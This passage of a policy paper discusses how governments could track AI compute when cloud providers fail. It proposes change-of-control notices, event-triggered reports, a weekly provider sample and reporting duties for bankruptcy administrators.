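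Suppose L was halfway through a training run of 10²⁶ operations on the 50,000 chips from B and needed another 29 days to finish. If it saved its progress and moved the run to the 30,000 chips from C, it would need 49 days and would have to stop whatever it was already doing on those chips. A government notified of the original run might think for weeks that the run had ended.

How easily L could find other chips is uncertain. For *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Kulp (2026) interviewed analysts and technology managers. Two expected a failed AI cloud's chips to stay in operation under a new owner or after a restructuring, perhaps at different prices. A third warned that replacement capacity was very hard to find. Another thought customers who only train models could move to another provider with some delay, but those who run models on live data would find it harder. If he is right,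 a failure is more likely to move training runs than to end them, and an official should look for a new site before concluding that a developer has abandoned a run.

The result is different when an owner goes bankrupt. If a lender seizes C's 50,000 chips, owned stock stays at 170,000 at first, while L loses 30,000. If the lender then sells the chips to a buyer abroad, the national stock falls to 120,000. An annual ownership report would eventually show that loss, but an official who wanted to examine the buyer would need to know about the sale before the chips left.

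### When spending falls and purchases rise

Spending can give a false alarm because a falling total may contain more chips. If spending falls by 25% and prices by 40%, then

purchases after ÷ purchases before = 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25

so purchases rise by 25%. In dollars, a company that spent $1 billion at $40,000 per chip got 25,000 chips. If it now spends $750 million at $24,000, it gets 31,250. These prices are invented, and nothing in the news of November 2026 suggests that new Nvidia chips had become 40% cheaper. Such discounts are more plausible for used chips from a company that has to sell quickly. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects financially strong companies with their own power supply to buy distressed rivals' assets at a discount. That would raise concentration even while the industry's spending fell.

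Something similar did happen with the use of AI models. From October to November, the number of tokens that customers paid to process rose 79% while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October. An official who saw only spending would have seen a sharp slowdown, although use grew much faster. Token counts don't measure compute either, since a small model needs far fewer operations per token than a large one. If customers moved to smaller models, compute may have risen by less than 79%.

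A report on purchases should therefore state the number and type of chips as well as the price. The price is still useful because an unusually low one can point officials to a distressed seller.

### Notices when control changes

The simplest remedy would be to require a notice within, say, five working days when someone new gains control over who uses a large cluster. That would cover a sale, a seizure by a lender and a change of main tenant. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would keep the number of notices small. The seller would have to count the whole cluster, even if it sold the chips in lots of 2,000, and name every buyer.

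Owners could also report in advance which lenders have a claim on a cluster. Waters, citing Bloomberg, describes a planned $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that involves chips in Dalton, Georgia, and depends on a contract with Meta. If CoreWeave defaulted, the banks might gain control of the chips while Meta was still using them. An official with CoreWeave, the banks and Meta already on file could contact them the same day.

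Such notices would take little work, because the parties to a loan or sale have already written down the details. False alarms would come mainly from refinancing and reorganisations within one corporate group. Officials could avoid most of them by asking for a notice only when control over access to the chips changes, not every time a loan moves between banks.

### Reports triggered by events

A second kind of report would cover events that don't change who controls the chips. A buyer would report if it cancelled an order for more than 10,000 chips, an owner if it idled a cluster of that size for two weeks, and a developer if it stopped or moved a training run it had already declared. In 2024, MIRI proposed prompt reports for unplanned training runs. The same idea would work for runs that end early.

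These triggers would produce more false alarms than change-of-control notices would. An owner may switch off a cluster for a network upgrade like the one that delayed IREN, and chips may sit in a warehouse because the building meant for them has no power. The form should include fields for the reason and the expected restart date. A developer could also claim that a run it had stopped was only paused, so officials would need to check again later.

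Falls in share prices would make a bad trigger for emergency surveys. Nvidia's shares had moved by more than 5% 18 times in the year to November 2026, according to International Business Times. If each move had triggered a survey, companies would have had to answer one about every three weeks, sometimes after a rise. A government could still prepare a short survey in advance and send it when officials have a specific reason. In 2023 and 2024, BIS took 88 days from the executive order to issue its first survey, which is too long in a crisis.

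### A weekly sample

Officials cannot work out customers' total compute use from notices about events. To measure it, a government could ask a sample of large providers for a few weekly figures, such as installed chips, chip-hours billed, idle chips and large leases that began or ended. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own most AI compute, but sampling only those five would be misleading here, because the companies in trouble were mostly smaller. A better sample would also include perhaps ten heavily indebted AI clouds.

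Assuming each report took four hours, the 15 companies would spend 3,120 hours a year on their 780 reports, well below the 5,000 hours that BIS estimated for its draft rule. Analysts would have to watch for false alarms. If one report in 50 looked alarming for an innocent reason, such as a customer finishing a large job, there would be about 16 false alarms a year, which a small office could follow up by telephone. A similar error rate across all 200 or more AI clouds would produce over 200 a year, which is a good argument for keeping the sample small.

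The sample is the best way to learn whether use is falling, but it is a weak way to find out who controls the hardware because it would not detect a company outside it that was quietly buying chips.

### Duties that survive a bankruptcy

A company is most likely to stop meeting its reporting duty when it becomes insolvent. Staff leave, and a court may appoint an administrator whose job is to recover as much money as possible for creditors. In other cases, the existing managers stay while they renegotiate the debts. The law should therefore place the duty on whoever controls the cluster, including an administrator or a lender. They would have to preserve the customer records and tell officials who the buyer was before completing a sale.

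Creditors could object that delay costs them money, because chips lose value with age. If a cluster worth $1 billion loses 30% of its value in a year, a two-week wait costs more than $10 million. Officials can avoid most of this cost by examining the bidders during the sale. Requiring notification is also less of a burden than requiring approval, which could frighten buyers away. Governments would still have to agree on how to handle a company with clusters in several countries, since each country may appoint its own administrator, as happened after Lehman's failure.

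The duty on administrators and the change-of-control notice deserve priority among the remedies for a shock, because they are inexpensive and cover moments when nobody would otherwise have to tell the government anything. The weekly sample is worth adding if officials have enough staff to read it.

### The risk of feeding a run

Publishing compute reports could make a crisis worse. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over three months. If a regulator announced that 30% of such a company's chips were idle, customers might refuse to pay in advance, and lenders might lend less against the chips. The company could then run out of money for hardware it had already ordered, even if the chips were idle only between customers. A leaked confidential report could have the same effect.

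Publishing nothing also has risks, as Barr's warning about opacity and the rumours after Lehman's failure suggest. Investors who cannot tell which companies are in trouble may sell shares in all of them. But people calmed down about Lehman after seeing a total that did not name the firms that owed money. A regulator could do the same with compute by keeping each company's figures confidential and publishing the sample's total chip-hours a few weeks late. With only 15 companies in the sample, it would have to check that nobody could work out a rival's figure by subtraction. It could also keep the power to publish a total immediately if rumours of mass cancellations differed greatly from the reported figures.
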